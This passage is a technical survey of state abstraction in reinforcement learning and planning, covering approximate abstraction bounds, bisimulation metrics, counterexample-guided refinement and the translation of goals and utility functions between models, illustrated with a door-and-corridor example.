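The proof first shows that action values in the smaller MDP differ from the original ones by at most ε/(1 − γ). The planner may overrate its chosen action by that much and underrate the best one by the same amount, so a single choice loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The planner may lose this much at every step, and summing the discounted losses multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ), giving 2ε/(1 − γ)².

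With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2, while the largest possible value of any state is 1/(1 − γ) = 10. At ε = 0.05 the bound reaches 10, so it rules nothing out. An agent that looks further ahead needs a much closer match, because with γ = 0.99 the bound rules nothing out once ε reaches 0.005. Setting ε to 0 makes the loss 0, which agrees with the exact theorem.

Abel and colleagues also prove a bound for merging states with nearly equal rewards and transition probabilities. It is much looser because it grows with the number of states:

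V\*(s) − Vπ(s) ≤ 2ε · (1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³.

For 20 states and γ = 0.9, this bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00028. Two further versions compare probability distributions derived from the optimal action values. All four are worst-case bounds, so the actual loss can be far smaller.

An agent can miss the goal altogether while losing only a little value. Consider a version of the corridor in which the run never ends and γ is 0.9. Each action taken in G earns 1, each action taken in cells 7 to 9 with the door open earns 0.995, and all others earn nothing. Shutting the door changes no optimal action value by more than 0.0095, so with ε = 0.01 the agent may drop the door variable everywhere.

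A planner without that variable has no reason to toggle. Suppose it always chooses to step right. An agent that starts in (7, open) then collects 0.995 per step forever, for a total value of 9.95. Toggling first would have given 9.995, so the agent loses less than half a per cent of the achievable value even though it never enters G.

The loss is small because the rewards barely distinguish success from failure. A designer can test whether an abstraction might merge goal states with non-goal states by comparing their optimal values. Merged states have optimal values within ε of each other, so no block can contain both kinds if every goal state's value exceeds every non-goal state's by more than ε. This margin is only 0.005 in the modified corridor but 1 in the original, where any ε below 1 keeps the goal intact.

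Some guarantees measure closeness by what the agent can observe, so they may not cover a goal that depends on something hidden. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) bounds the loss from merging by 2 · L · T · ε, where L measures how sensitive the reward is to differences in observation, T is the number of steps and ε measures how far the merged model's observations differ from the original's. In the Tiger problem, a standard test case, an agent must open one of two doors and receives a penalty of 100 if a tiger is behind it. The penalty depends on the tiger's position, which the observation sequence does not contain. L is then 110, and the paper calls the bound vacuous for that reward.

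*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that weighting differences by how often a policy visits each state allows further compression. In its example of an endless chain, the whole task can collapse into one state if the policy always moves right, but not if it always moves left. If an agent uses such weights before it has learned to reach its goal, the goal states have little or no weight and may be merged into a larger block.

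### When bisimulation and model-irrelevance differ

Many authors use "model-irrelevance" and "bisimulation" for the same thing. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for instance, defines approximate model-irrelevance as approximate bisimulation, with one error for rewards and another for transitions. The transition error is the sum of the differences in the probability of moving to each block.

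*On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* (2025) reports that model-irrelevance implies bisimulation but not the reverse, so bisimulation permits coarser abstractions. The two are identical under the pair of equations given earlier, so this result must rest on a looser notion of bisimulation. The paper describes bisimulation as a metric-based approach, which replaces a yes-or-no test with a distance between states.

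A distance of this kind can be small where the transition error is large. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) explains that differences in transitions affect a bisimulation metric only through the differences in reward they lead to. For example, if we merge only (8, shut) and (8, open) in the modified corridor, a step right leads to (9, shut) from the first and (9, open) from the second. These are separate blocks, so the transition error is 2, the largest possible. But the rewards that follow never differ by more than 0.005 per step, which adds up to a distance of only 0.05. The two states are close under the metric although only one is in G, so a metric built from rewards alone needs the same check on goal membership as the other approximate methods.

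The 2025 paper also compares two ways of lifting a policy from the blocks back to the original states, which it calls naive and smart refinement. It proves a strictly better regret bound for smart refinement, which also did better in experiments on Garnet MDPs, a family of randomly generated test problems. The paper explains the improvement partly through the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. A wide gap lets an agent choose correctly even when its value estimates are somewhat wrong.

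It presents its regret bounds as the first for approximate bisimulation, but that claim needs some qualification. According to *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, the 2016 work on approximate abstraction already leads to error bounds for policies planned on blocks built from the original bisimulation metric. The same paper reports an apparent gap in a 2008 proof for lax bisimulation, a looser relation that can match an action in one state with a different action in another. For example, in a corridor with a goal at each end, cells 2 and 7 match if you swap left and right. *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Ravindran, 2004) builds a general theory of abstraction on such structure-preserving maps between MDPs, called homomorphisms.

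Metrics can also compare states in different MDPs, which matters when an agent reuses a policy. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) tests such a metric on random Garnet MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. The new metric gave significantly tighter bounds on the error from merging states than the older metric did. Its bound on the regret from transferring a policy held throughout, whereas an earlier measure of similarity between MDPs failed to bound that regret.

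### Reusing an abstraction in a new task

An agent that has to solve a task before it can simplify it gains nothing on that task. The effort can pay off if the abstraction carries over to others. Jong and Stone observe that discovering structure is harder than learning a policy, and they propose finding abstractions in easy domains and transferring them to hard ones. Walsh and colleagues extend this idea to all five classes with GATA, the General Abstraction Transfer Algorithm, which works as follows:

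1. solve a sample of source tasks;
2. compute an abstraction of each one from the chosen class;
3. find which state variables each abstraction depends on;
4. keep every variable that is relevant in at least one source task;
5. apply the resulting abstraction to the new task and plan or learn there.

An agent that knows the source models and uses the one-step condition can skip the solving step. A variable is irrelevant to an abstraction if states that differ only in that variable always share a block. The paper's printed definition gives this as the condition for relevance, but its results make sense only if it is the condition for irrelevance. Keeping every variable that was relevant in at least one source task is cautious, because it may keep a variable the new task doesn't need but doesn't discard any that a source task needed.

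The paper's example is a small grid with four variables: X, Y, Color and Counter. Color and Counter each take d values, and d changes from task to task. Two actions, available anywhere, each raise a different one of these two variables by one and wrap round at the top. Raising Counter costs 1, while raising Color costs 1 plus the current value of Color.

Preserving optimal action values requires Color, Y and X, because the cost of one action depends on Color. Preserving an optimal action and its value requires only Y and X. When GATA preserves only the optimal action, it keeps only X. The full state space grows with d² and the abstraction that keeps Color grows with d, while the two smaller abstractions stay the same size. But standard planning with X alone gives a suboptimal policy in the new task. Walsh and colleagues therefore recommend preserving an optimal action and its value as the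 smallest option that guarantees optimal planning.

GATA can make the same mistake in the corridor if it starts from the two-block abstraction, where the door is irrelevant because it never affects which block a state is in. A longer corridor with the same kind of goal would then get a state space without a door, and the planner would again be unable to distinguish toggling from stepping right. Preserving an optimal action and its value prevents this, since (5, shut) and (5, open) are different distances from the goal.

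Even that choice offers no protection if the source tasks are unrepresentative. Suppose the door was shut and jammed in every source task. The door's condition could not have affected any optimal value, so GATA drops that variable, and an agent in a new corridor with a working door cannot tell whether it has reached G. The theorems for GATA assume many source tasks, and the paper acknowledges that the selected variables may be insufficient if there are few sources or the new task is rare. A simple precaution is to treat every variable on which G depends as relevant, whatever the source tasks indicate.

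An agent often has only data to judge an abstraction by. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based RL* (2015) studies how to choose between two abstractions, one a refinement of the other, when the agent must estimate their quality. It finds that, for this purpose, an earlier guarantee for agents that learn as they act is no better than always choosing the finest abstraction. Checking whether an abstraction preserves goal membership is easier, because an agent that has G and the abstraction map can run the expressibility test without estimating rewards or transition probabilities.

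## Splitting states where the goal or the plan requires it

To merge states by their optimal values, an agent has to know those values first. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) splits blocks of states instead of merging states. The agent starts with very few blocks, makes a plan with them and tries the plan on the fine states. If the plan fails, the agent splits the block where the plan first went wrong and plans again.

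### Origins in model checking

The method comes from model checking, the automatic search for a run of a program or circuit that violates a stated property. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues applied it to systems too large to search state by state in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). Their coarse model keeps every real run but, like Saribatur and Eiter's smaller programs, can add spurious ones, which match no real run. A coarse run that violates the property may therefore be a spurious counterexample.

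Clarke and colleagues use the example of a traffic light that turns from red to green to yellow and back to red. Merging green and yellow into "go" creates a coarse run that stays in "go" forever, even though the real light always returns to red. They look for the shortest opening stretch of the coarse run that no real run matches, and split the last block in it. In this example, the split separates green from yellow.

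There are often several ways to split a block, and the best one leaves the fewest blocks to search later. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the best split is NP-hard, so they use a fast method that may split more than necessary. Two existing versions of the model checker could not finish verifying a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches. The new method simplified 144 variables, refined the model three times and found a subtle error.

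Clarke and colleagues put fine states in the same starting block only if the states agree on every basic condition in the program or the property. The conditions in the property therefore pass the expressibility test before the first refinement, and no later split can make them fail it.

### The loop in planning

Seipp and Helmert (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Cartesian Abstraction Refinement for Classical Planning*, use the same loop to look for plans instead of errors. In classical planning, the agent knows its start state and every action has a single definite outcome. The loop has four steps:

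1. Find a cheapest plan in the coarse model. If there is none, the real task has no solution, because every real plan has a coarse counterpart.
2. Carry out the plan's actions one at a time from the real start state.
3. If nothing fails and the last state is a goal state, return the plan. It is optimal, because coarse costs never exceed real ones.
4. Otherwise, split the block where the first failure occurred, update the moves into and out of it, and return to step 1.

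In *Planning and Optimization E14. Cartesian Abstractions*, Helmert and Röger (2025) name three kinds of failure, or flaw. Let s be the fine state the agent is in when the plan fails, and let c be the set of states in the same block where that failure would not have occurred.

- **Precondition flaw:** the agent cannot apply the next action in s. The set c contains the states in the block where it can.
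- **Deviation flaw:** the agent can apply the action, but it leads from s to a different block from the one the plan predicted. The set c contains the states from which it leads to the predicted block.
- **Goal flaw:** the plan is complete, but s is not a goal state. The set c contains the goal states in the block.

The split puts s on one side and all of c on the other, so the same failure can't happen again. After a goal flaw, the side with s contains no goal states. Seipp and Helmert split on a variable where s differs from every state in c, and they put the values that occur in neither s nor c on the side with s. They expect that side to be further from the goal, because the rest of the plan might still work from c, so putting more states there may raise more cost estimates.

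Their blocks are Cartesian: each block has a set of allowed values for every variable and contains all combinations of them. "Shut and x below 7" is one block, with seven allowed positions and one allowed door state. A split divides the allowed values of one variable in one block, so it adds one block to the model. Pattern databases, a common alternative, keep or drop whole variables, so each refinement at least doubles the number of blocks. The splits form a binary tree that serves as the abstraction map. To find the block for a fine state, the agent starts at the root and checks one variable at each branch.

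Seipp and Helmert's example shows all three flaws. A robot with one gripper has to carry a ball from room A to room B. The loop starts with one block, so the optimal plan is to do nothing. This is a goal flaw, so the loop splits off the states where the ball is in room B. The next plan is to drop the ball in room B, but the robot is in room A with an empty gripper, which is a precondition flaw.

Splitting by the robot's position gives the plan "move, drop", which fails because the gripper is still empty. After a split by the ball's position, the lowest-cost plan is still "move, drop". This time the flaw is a deviation, because the robot is holding the ball after the move in the coarse plan but not when the plan is executed. One more split leads to "grab, move, drop", which works. The coarse cost has gone from 0 to 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the model now has five blocks for the task's six states.

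### Why the goal comes first

A loop that starts from one block can find a correct plan without producing a block that contains only goal states. Suppose the agent in the corridor starts at (7, open). The empty plan ends in a goal flaw, and the agent's position already satisfies the goal, so the loop can only split by the door. The next plan is to toggle the door, which takes the agent to (7, shut), a goal state. The loop then stops with two blocks, "open" and "shut". The "shut" block contains seven non-goal states as well as the three goal states, so it is a goal block only under the outer reading.

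In *New Refinement Strategies for Cartesian Abstractions*, Speck and Seipp separate goal states from non-goal states before the refinement loop starts. Every block then lies wholly inside or outside G, so a plan cannot end in a non-goal state of a goal block, and the loop only has to handle precondition and deviation flaws.

In the corridor, this preparation takes two splits, one by whether the door is open or shut and one that divides the shut states at x = 7. Some goals need more than one goal block. For example, "in cell 7 or higher with the door shut, or in cell 0 with it open" needs at least two Cartesian blocks, because it can't be written as one set of cells combined with one set of door states.

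### Three rounds in the corridor

Starting from (0, open), the first three rounds go as follows.

| Round | Blocks | Coarse plan | Coarse cost | First failure | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | toggle | 1 | toggle leads to (0, shut), outside G | "open" into x ≤ 6 and x ≥ 7 |
| 2 | 4 | toggle, step right | 2 | the step leads to (1, shut), outside G | "shut and x below 7" into x ≤ 5 and x = 6 |
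| 3 | 5 | step right, toggle | 2 | the step leads to (1, open), not to x ≥ 7 | "open and x ≤ 6" into x ≤ 5 and x = 6 |

In round 1, the coarse model has a move from "open" to the goal because toggling works from cells 7 to 9. The agent is in cell 0, so it deviates from the plan. The split separates the open states with x at least 7, which are exactly the states where toggling would have worked, from the rest.

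In round 2, two plans cost 2, and the table traces the one that shuts the door first. That plan works only if one step right from "shut and x below 7" reaches the goal, which happens only from cell 6. Splitting off that cell does not raise the cost, because the coarse model still allows a single step from "open and x ≤ 6" to "open and x ≥ 7". The split in round 3 removes this shortcut, and the next coarse plan costs 3.

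Every action is available everywhere in the corridor, so all the failures are deviations. The true cost is 8, and from here it takes two splits to raise the coarse cost by 1. The loop ends after 13 splits, with 16 blocks. Three open states share one block, the three goal states share another, and every other state has its own. There are only four fewer blocks than the 20 states because any optimal plan from cell 0 has to pass through every cell up to 7.

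The final model still merges (7, open) with (8, open), although stepping left has a different optimal value in each. They stay merged because the loop stops splitting once it finds one plan that works. Splitting until no action could reveal a difference between states in the same block would produce a bisimulation.

### How well the loop works

On hard tasks, Seipp and Helmert stop the loop early, after at most 15 minutes, and use the coarse costs as estimates in an A\* search. They tested this on 1,667 tasks from the International Planning Competitions of 1998 to 2014, with 30 minutes and 2 GiB of memory for each task.

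| Source of the cost estimates | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One CEGAR model | 682 |
| One CEGAR model per goal condition | 744 |
| One CEGAR model per landmark | 749 |
| The same, with less repeated work | 779 |
| Improved landmark models, then goal-condition models | 790 |
| Post-hoc optimization | 737 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 752 |
| Pattern databases chosen by hill climbing | 860 |

A landmark is a fact that must hold at some point in every plan. The last three rows show earlier abstraction methods, each of which solved more tasks than a single CEGAR model. One reason is that returns diminish as the model grows. If the cost estimate rises with the base-2 logarithm of the number of blocks, raising it by 1 requires twice as many blocks.

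Building several smaller models helps only if they cover different parts of the task. When Seipp and Helmert repeated the same loop, ten models solved 682 tasks, no more than a single model did, and a thousand solved only 515.

Separate models for each goal condition do better because the agent can add their costs, provided it does not count the same action twice. In the corridor, a model for "the door is shut" needs two blocks and gives a cost of 1 from (0, open). A model for "x is at least 7" needs eight blocks and gives a cost of 7. Toggles count only in the first model and steps only in the second, so the sum of 8 is a valid estimate, and here it is exact. Together the two models have ten blocks, compared with 16 in the single model. Neither model alone can express G, but the agent is in G exactly when both conditions hold.

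The best combination still solved 70 fewer tasks than the pattern databases, although it did better in 8 of the 40 domains. With unlimited time and memory, CEGAR also finds an optimal plan or proves that none exists, while hill climbing can get stuck.

### Which failure to repair

A coarse model often has many optimal plans, and some may already work. Speck and Seipp therefore try all of them at once and prefer to repair failures near the goal. They construct a family of tasks in which the original loop can need arbitrarily more blocks than this strategy.

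Collecting every failure takes time. On 1,827 competition tasks, the original loop solved 499 during refinement. Collecting all the failures and then repairing only one near the goal solved fewer, 382 or 393 depending on how the block was split. Repairing failures in batches, with splits chosen to fix as many as possible, solved 534. After the A\* search, the gap narrowed to 812 tasks against 802.

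In *New Flaw Search Strategies in CEGAR for Cartesian Abstractions*, Pozo, Torralba and Linares López (2026) look for failures beyond the first one. In their example, a truck that starts at R has to bring two packages, p and q, from L to R. The coarse model ignores the truck's position, and its goal block does not distinguish between p being at R and p being in the truck. Its plan has three actions (pick up q, pick up p and drop q at R), but the real task needs six.

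This plan fails at once when run forwards, because the truck is not at L. It fails at the end of the plan when run backwards from the goal, because p would still be in the truck. In the middle, the truck also picks up q at L and drops it at R without driving there, which is a fault whatever the start or goal. To find such faults, Pozo and colleagues continue past each failure as though the action had worked.

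In about 99% of cases with a single model, the backward check found a failure closer to the goal than the forward check did. This matters because splitting a block can raise the estimates of blocks whose plans pass through it, and more plans tend to pass through blocks near the goal. The forward check is better at finding a working plan because it concentrates on states the agent reaches.

The forward check can also reject a plan that works. Suppose the goal consists of two blocks, (7, shut) and a block containing (8, shut) and (9, shut), and the agent starts at (7, open). If the coarse plan predicts that toggling leads to the larger block, the agent lands in (7, shut) instead, which is still in the goal. The backward check accepts this plan because it only tests whether the actions lead from the start to some goal state.

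Pozo and colleagues report that most coarse plans contain many failures, and that the choice of which to repair strongly affects the quality of the estimates. Their strategies greatly improve on repairing the first forward failure and give stronger estimates than earlier planners based on Cartesian blocks. No strategy was best in every domain.

### Keeping what the coarse plan achieved

CEGAR discards a coarse plan that fails. Many hierarchical planners instead keep its actions and insert others between them to satisfy conditions that the coarse model left out. This can save much search, but an inserted action might undo something the coarse plan achieved.

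Knoblock (1994), in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, studies a property that rules this out, called ordered monotonicity. An abstraction has this property if no refinement of any coarse plan changes the conditions that the coarse plan established. His program ALPINE ensures this by putting all the variables that an action changes at the same level of detail, and the variables in its preconditions at that level or a more detailed one. If the coarse level contains every variable in the definition of G, a coarse plan that ends in G still ends there after refinement.

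This can fail. Suppose the door now stands between cells 6 and 7, and the agent can pass only when it is open. The agent starts at (0, shut) and has the same goal as before. If the coarse model contains only the door, its goal is already satisfied and the coarse plan is empty. But to reach cell 7 the agent has to open the door, which undoes the condition that was already satisfied. If the coarse model contains only the position, the coarse plan is seven steps right. Refinement then adds one toggle before the door and one after it, and neither changes the position. ALPINE's rule puts position before the door because stepping through the doorway changes the position and requires an open door.

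Ordered monotonicity does not guarantee that a refinement exists. Bacchus and Yang (1994) define a stronger guarantee, the downward refinement property, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*. An abstraction has this property if, whenever the real task has a solution, every coarse solution can be refined into a real one. A planner then never has to abandon a coarse plan and look for another.

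The difference shows up when two equally long routes lead to the goal, each through its own door. If the coarse model leaves out the doors, either route is a valid coarse plan. Opening a door never changes the agent's position, so ordered monotonicity holds. But if one door is jammed, a planner that has chosen that route cannot complete its plan and has to backtrack.

A coarse plan that can always be refined may still be a bad one to keep. Bäckström and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies Can Be Exponentially Less Efficient*, prove that abstraction hierarchies, including those that ALPINE builds, can slow planning exponentially and produce plans exponentially longer than necessary. They also show that finding hierarchies that reliably lead to nearly optimal plans is computationally hard.

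Adding a lever to the original corridor shows how a plan can become so long. Pulling it moves the agent to cell 7 and shuts the door, but the lever works only when the last of n switches is on and the others are off. All the switches start off. The agent can flip the first switch at any time, and any other only when the switch just before it is on and all earlier ones are off. Reaching the required setting takes 2ⁿ − 1 flips.

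If the coarse model leaves out the switches, pulling the lever costs 1 and walking to the goal costs 8, so the planner chooses the lever. It can refine that plan without changing the agent's position or the door until the lever moves, so both properties hold. With ten switches, though, the refined plan has 1,024 actions. CEGAR would split blocks by the switches when pulling the lever failed, which would raise the coarse cost of using the lever. Once that cost exceeded 8, the agent would walk without having worked out how to set all ten switches.

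## Carrying the goal over when the translation is known

An agent with a translation map τ from new states to old ones can restate its goal region G as the pullback τ⁻¹(G), the set of new states that τ sends into G. This works if τ sends every new state to a single old state, which refinement guarantees because each new state lies inside exactly one old state. Any goal region therefore has a pullback under refinement, however irregular its shape.

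The pullback also preserves "and", "or" and "not". Each new state s′ translates to a single old state τ(s′), which is either in a given region or not. The pullback of "A and B" is therefore the overlap of the pullbacks of A and B, and the same reasoning covers "or" and "not". This lets an agent translate a goal's conditions one at a time and combine the results, which is not safe with the inner and outer readings.

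This no longer holds when the map is probabilistic. In the eight-cell corridor, new cell 5 corresponds to old cell 6 with probability 0.6 and to old cell 7 with probability 0.4. Suppose the agent accepts a condition once its probability reaches 0.7. It then rejects both "in cell 6" and "in cell 7" but accepts "in cell 6 or in cell 7", which has probability 1. The agent should compute the probability of the whole goal before applying any threshold.

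A pullback can also be empty. If a better survey shows that the corridor ends after cell 6, no new state corresponds to cells 7 to 9, so no new state is in the goal. The translation is correct, but the agent has nothing to aim for, so it should check for an empty goal before planning.

### Two changes of variables

Suppose the corridor turns out to be two rooms of five cells each. The new model describes the agent's position by a room number r, which is 0 or 1, and an offset o from 0 to 4 within the room. The translation is x = 5r + o, so "x is at least 7" becomes "5r + o is at least 7". In room 0 the sum never exceeds 4, so no state there qualifies. In room 1 the offset must be at least 2. The whole goal becomes "r = 1, o is at least 2 and the door is shut", which is again 3 states out of 20.

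The translation loses nothing, because the old and new states match one to one. The optimal values don't change either. But the goal now depends on both position variables. "o is at least 2" on its own would also admit cells 2 to 4, and "r = 1" on its own would also admit cells 5 and 6. If the agent later drops the offset to save memory, the goal will fail the expressibility test.

In the second case, each of the ten cells is split into ten smaller ones, numbered f = 0 to 99. The map is τ(f) = ⌊f/10⌋, which is at least 7 exactly when f is at least 70. With the door included, the goal contains 30 of the 200 states. All 30 satisfy the goal equally, although the person who set it might prefer some to others now that they are separate states in the model.

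### When a utility function becomes a staircase

The same split causes trouble for a utility function. Suppose the agent now wants only to be as far right as possible, with U(x) = x on the ten old positions. De Blanc's rule is to translate the new position into an old one and then apply the old function, which gives U′(f) = ⌊f/10⌋ on the hundred new positions. This function is 6 from position 60 to 69 and jumps to 7 at position 70, so an agent starting at 60 gains nothing from its first nine steps to the right and a full unit from the tenth.

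The objection is that U′ is well defined but probably not what the agent should want. Someone who preferred every old position to the one on its left would presumably want something like f/10. The fault resembles aliasing in signal processing, where sampling a signal too coarsely produces patterns that the signal did not contain. Engineers can smooth such patterns out, but their methods need states that sit naturally on a line or in a space with distances, and many state spaces lack that structure.

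A more general remedy is to start with a prior, a probability for every possible utility function on the new states. The agent then picks the most probable function whose average over the new states inside each old state x equals the old utility:

average of U′(f) over all f with τ(f) = x  =  U(x).

The constraint barely narrows the choice of function. The staircase satisfies it, and so does any other function whose ten values inside each old cell average to the value required for that cell. The function f/10 narrowly fails because its average over positions 0 to 9 is 0.45 instead of 0. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere makes it satisfy the constraint without changing any of the agent's choices.

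The choice of utility function therefore depends almost entirely on the prior. The prior might favour smooth functions, which give similar utilities to states that the agent can easily move between. It might instead favour symmetric functions, which ignore differences that don't affect the agent's actions, or functions that a short and fast program can compute. The designer has to supply these preferences because the old utility function contains none of them.

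There is a reply to the objection. De Blanc allows τ to be probabilistic, and U′ is then a weighted average of old utilities:

U′(f) = Σₓ τ(x | f) · U(x).

If the weights change gradually from one new position to the next, so does U′. For example, the map could divide each new position between the two old cells with the nearest centres, giving more weight to the closer one. Cell 6 has its centre at 64.5 and cell 7 at 74.5, so position 67 counts as cell 6 with weight 0.75 and as cell 7 with weight 0.25. Its utility is therefore 6.25. Between the centres of the first and last cells, this map gives U′ = f/10 − 0.45.

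The reply shows that a translated utility function need not jump, but not that the agent's will be smooth. Position 67 lies wholly inside cell 6, so the refinement's own map assigns it to cell 6 with certainty and produces the staircase. Someone has to choose the blended map instead, and the obvious reason to choose it is the same smoothness assumption that the prior was meant to express.

### The edge of a goal region

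Every state is either in the goal region or outside it, so there are no steps within the region. The pullback treats all 30 new goal states alike, just as the old goal treated the 3 old ones. Along the corridor, membership changes only between positions 69 and 70, where the goal begins, as it should.

The jump's location is less certain, because the edge keeps the old model's resolution. With one-metre cells, the person who set the goal could only put the edge at a whole metre. Suppose they wanted the agent beyond a mark at 7.9 metres and chose cell 7 because it contained the mark. The pullback then accepts positions 70 to 78, which all fall short of the mark. The edge is 0.9 metres off, and this kind of error can be almost as large as an old cell. Rounding to the nearest cell edge would have limited the error to half a cell.

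Making the new cells smaller doesn't reduce the error, because the pullback always leaves the edge at seven metres. The blended map doesn't reduce it either. Under that map, the probability of being in cell 7 or beyond rises from 0.05 at position 65 to 0.95 at position 74, and a threshold of one half puts the edge back between 69 and 70.

This error especially affects an efficient agent because it stops as soon as it enters the goal. Coming from the left with the door shut, it stops at position 70, the most doubtful state in the region. If it cannot ask where the edge should be, it can move the edge inwards by one old cell, to position 80, which adds ten steps. Meyer and colleagues similarly shrank their ship's target, but to allow for error in the ship's position rather than in the goal.

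### Translating a formula term by term

In the two-room corridor, translating the goal meant replacing each x with 5r + o. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, build a general method on this kind of substitution. They work in the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world. A situation is a history consisting of the initial situation and the actions taken since. A fluent is a condition, such as "the door is open", that can hold in one situation and not in another. A theory in this logic lists what is true at the start, when each action is possible and what each action changes.

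Banihashemi and colleagues take two such theories of the same agent, a high-level one and a more detailed low-level one. A refinement mapping m gives every high-level fluent a low-level formula that defines it, and every high-level action a low-level program that carries it out. In their example, an agent has to take a shipment from a warehouse to a cafe:

| High-level term | Low-level translation |
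|---|---|
| the shipment is delivered | it is unloaded and signed for |
| the shipment has priority | the weather is bad or the shipment is express |
| deliver the shipment | unload it, then get a signature |
| take route A | take a road to location L1, then a road from there to the destination |

To translate a goal φ into m(φ), the agent replaces each high-level fluent with its low-level formula and leaves every "and", "or" and "not" in place. For example, "delivered" becomes "unloaded and signed for", so an agent that has unloaded the shipment but has no signature knows that it has not finished.

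The mapping m translates the terms of a coarse formula into detailed ones, whereas τ translates detailed states into coarse ones. Although they run in opposite directions, the two agree on the goal. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that if a high-level situation and a low-level one agree on every high-level fluent, then φ holds in the first exactly when m(φ) holds in the second, which is the pullback rule written for formulas.

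### What sound and complete abstractions guarantee

A high-level plan may fail to reach the goal even if the goal is translated correctly. The high-level theory might allow an action that no low-level program can carry out, or it might get an action's effects wrong. Either theory may also leave facts open, such as whether the door is shut at the start. Logicians call each complete way of settling those facts consistently with the theory a model of the theory.

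A high-level model matches a low-level one if there is a bisimulation between them. Their initial situations have to agree on every high-level fluent. Each high-level action must be possible exactly when its program can run, and carrying out both must lead to situations that match in the same way. Banihashemi and colleagues then define two properties:

- The high-level theory is a **sound abstraction** if every low-level model has a matching high-level model.
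- It is a **complete abstraction** if every high-level model has a matching low-level model.

If an abstraction is sound and the high-level theory implies that a plan is possible and achieves φ, then the low-level theory implies that some way of carrying out the plan is possible and achieves m(φ). The agent can also work out the details one action at a time without backtracking, so a sound abstraction has the downward refinement property that Bacchus and Yang defined for hierarchical planning. However, if the low-level theory leaves facts open, the details that work may differ from model to model, and there may be no single sequence of actions that the agent can choose in advance.

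Completeness means that if the low-level theory implies that some way of carrying out a high-level plan achieves m(φ), then the high-level theory implies that the plan achieves φ. This does not cover low-level plans that do not carry out any sequence of high-level actions.

The shipment theory is sound but not complete. One high-level plan takes route A to a junction, then route C to the cafe, and then delivers. Soundness guarantees that this plan can work, and at the low level it consists of four stretches of road, the unloading and the signature. But the high-level theory leaves open whether the shipment has priority, so it does not rule out finishing by route B, which is closed to priority shipments. The low-level theory does rule it out, because it includes the fact that the shipment is express. This difference does not affect a planner that accepts only plans it can prove will work,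 since the high-level theory does not imply that route B works. The abstraction becomes complete as well if the high-level theory includes a full description of the routes and the fact that the shipment has priority.

A complete abstraction that is not sound is more dangerous. Suppose the low-level theory of the corridor does not specify whether the door starts open or shut, while the high-level theory specifies that it starts shut. Every high-level model has a matching low-level model, so the abstraction is complete. The high-level theory implies that seven steps right from cell 0 reach the goal, but they do not if the door starts open.

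Neither property helps with a goal, such as "the shipment is unloaded", that is not the translation of any high-level formula. A shipment still on the truck and one unloaded but not signed for both count as "not delivered", and no other high-level fluent separates them. This is another mixed block, so the designer has to add a high-level fluent before the agent can plan for that goal at the high level.

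### Computing an abstraction automatically

In the shipment example, people wrote both theories and the mapping by hand. If the low-level theory and the mapping are given, a program may be able to derive the high-level theory by forgetting, which removes a term from a theory but keeps every consequence that does not mention it. Banihashemi and colleagues report an earlier result that a sound and complete abstraction can always be computed if the theory is propositional (it makes no general statements about objects) and the current values of the high-level fluents determine which high-level actions are possible and what they do.

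Forgetting is hard to compute in general. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* by restricting the mapping so that rewriting formulas is enough. Their example has a gripper, some blocks and a special block C. The high-level theory has only two fluents: whether the gripper holds a block, and the number of blocks above C. The method derives that picking up the topmost block above C is possible when the gripper is empty and the number is positive, and that doing so lowers the number by one. A goal of "the number is 0" would translate into "no block is above C", however many blocks there are.

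The mapping must satisfy six severe restrictions. For example, each high-level action must correspond to a single low-level action, which rules out "deliver" because it has two steps. Fang and colleagues have no way to check four of the restrictions just by inspecting a mapping's form. They had not yet implemented the method.

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning*, implemented a method that also constructs the mapping. They look for one plan that solves every task of a certain kind, whatever the number of objects. Their program groups indistinguishable objects into bags and keeps a count for each bag. In one example, the agent must push balls out of room S, some to room A and the rest to room B. The abstraction has six counts, one for each combination of a ball's current room and its target room. The plan is to push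 the balls meant for A from S to A until none of them are left in S, and to do the same for B.

With ten balls for each target, the balls can be spread over the three rooms in about 3.5 billion ways, but the six counts can take only 4,356 combinations of values. The counts can still express the goal because the program never puts two balls in the same bag unless they have the same target. The translated goal is that all four counts of balls in a wrong room are zero. Every ball is always in exactly one room, so a ball that is in no wrong room must be in the right one. Dong and colleagues prove in general that the translated goal holds exactly when the original does. They make this equivalence part of their definitions of sound and complete abstraction, so an abstraction whose counts cannot express the goal would not meet them.

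Their guarantee covers domains in which no action changes any count by more than one. No algorithm can always decide whether a planning problem that uses these counts has a solution. Their solver returns only correct plans, but it can miss some that exist, even when the abstraction is sound and complete.

Language models can propose abstractions without any such restriction on the domain, but with no guarantee. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) uses them to abstract individual planning tasks. In *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Cui, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked four models for abstractions that would work across many tasks. Each model had to propose new variables, define them in terms of the old ones, and translate the starting state, the actions and the goal. In a task about moving balls between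 rooms, GPT-5.2 introduced a variable N for the number of balls not yet in their target rooms, so the central condition of the goal became N = 0.

A program then tested each proposal on sample tasks. It checked whether the abstract problem had a solution, whether that solution worked on the abstract version of each sample, whether real actions could carry it out, and whether those actions reached the real goal. It reported any failure to the model, which had up to ten attempts to fix it. The table gives the share of ten new tasks that the resulting abstractions solved, averaged over four runs. It omits two domains, Spanner and Forest, in which no model's abstraction solved any task.

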